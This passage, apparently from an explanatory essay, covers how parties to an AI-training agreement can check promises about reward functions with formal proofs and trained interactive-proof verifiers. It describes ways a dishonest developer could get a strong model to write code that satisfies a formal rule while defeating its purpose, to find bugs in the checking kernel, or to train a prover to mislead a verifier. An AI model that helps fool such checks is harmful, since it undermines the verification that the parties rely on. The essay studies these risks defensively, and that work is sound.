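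These are single projects with expert reviewers, so they do not show how often models mistranslate a rule. The theorems were also fairly precise before the models started. Promise B is a single English sentence, and even a perfect translator would have to decide what it means, such as whether it allows a penalty for rambling. A model can list the possible readings and write an equation for each, but the parties have to choose one.

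The parties can test the formal rule before signing. They can ask a model that has never seen the promise to translate the rule into plain English, then compare the translation with the promise. A better test uses reward functions that everyone agrees break the promise. If a model can prove that one of them satisfies the rule, the rule has a gap. The parties should also test harmless reward functions, because the rule is too strict if any of them fail it.

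None of this involves secret files, so each side can use as many models and experts as it likes. Most of the judgment here happens once, in the open, whereas a model judge makes its judgments out of the verifier's sight in every audit. However, the rule cannot adapt to a technique that nobody had thought of when the parties wrote it.

### What better theorem-proving changes

A model that can formalise a research-level theorem should have little trouble formalising a function that keeps the text after the last bar. More of the honest developers will therefore be able to produce proofs, and the parties to an agreement can more reasonably treat a missing proof as a warning sign.

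Better models do not make an accepted proof more reliable, because its reliability does not depend on who wrote it. They also give a dishonest developer new ways to cheat. The developer could ask a strong model for training code that satisfies the formal rule but defeats its purpose, for example by moving the forbidden scoring from the reward function into a filter that discards transcripts. The developer could also use the model to search for bugs in the kernel or the checking program, so the parties should run the same search themselves before they rely on either.

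### Models trained to convince a verifier

A formal proof is a single message, but in an interactive proof the verifier can also ask questions. Researchers have trained models to take part in such exchanges. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound against every possible prover.

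Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 30 and 42 it is 6. The model proves this by supplying the multipliers 3 and −2:

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it cannot be larger than 6. No false answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero.

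The model can prove its answers only on average. After basic training, a small model gave the right answer for 98.8% of pairs but proved it for only 60.3%. Training on the intermediate steps of the calculation raised the share it proved to 96%. In an audit, failures on the remaining 4% would inconvenience honest developers but would not help a cheat. The method requires an exact definition of a correct answer, so it cannot replace a judge for vague rules.

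In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) also train the verifier. They target tasks that are impractical to specify formally, such as deciding whether a program does what an English description asks. They treat the exchange as a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then chooses its best response. If the players' scores depend on the worst case, the two strategies form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of this game. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that equilibria of an extended game give zero-knowledge proofs.

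The theorems do not show that training will reach such an equilibrium. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini checked Python programs, some with a subtle bug, while the stronger GPT-4o acted as the prover. The best methods improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Most also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, which a cheater would look for. In a separate test on small graphs, leakage tended to fall as the prover's incentive for secrecy rose, but the test does not establish a limit on what a more capable verifier could learn.

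Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the training rewards the prover for misleading the verifier. A developer could use the same training to produce a model good at fooling the verifier, so the parties would have to test a trained verifier against deliberate attacks, as they would any other model judge.
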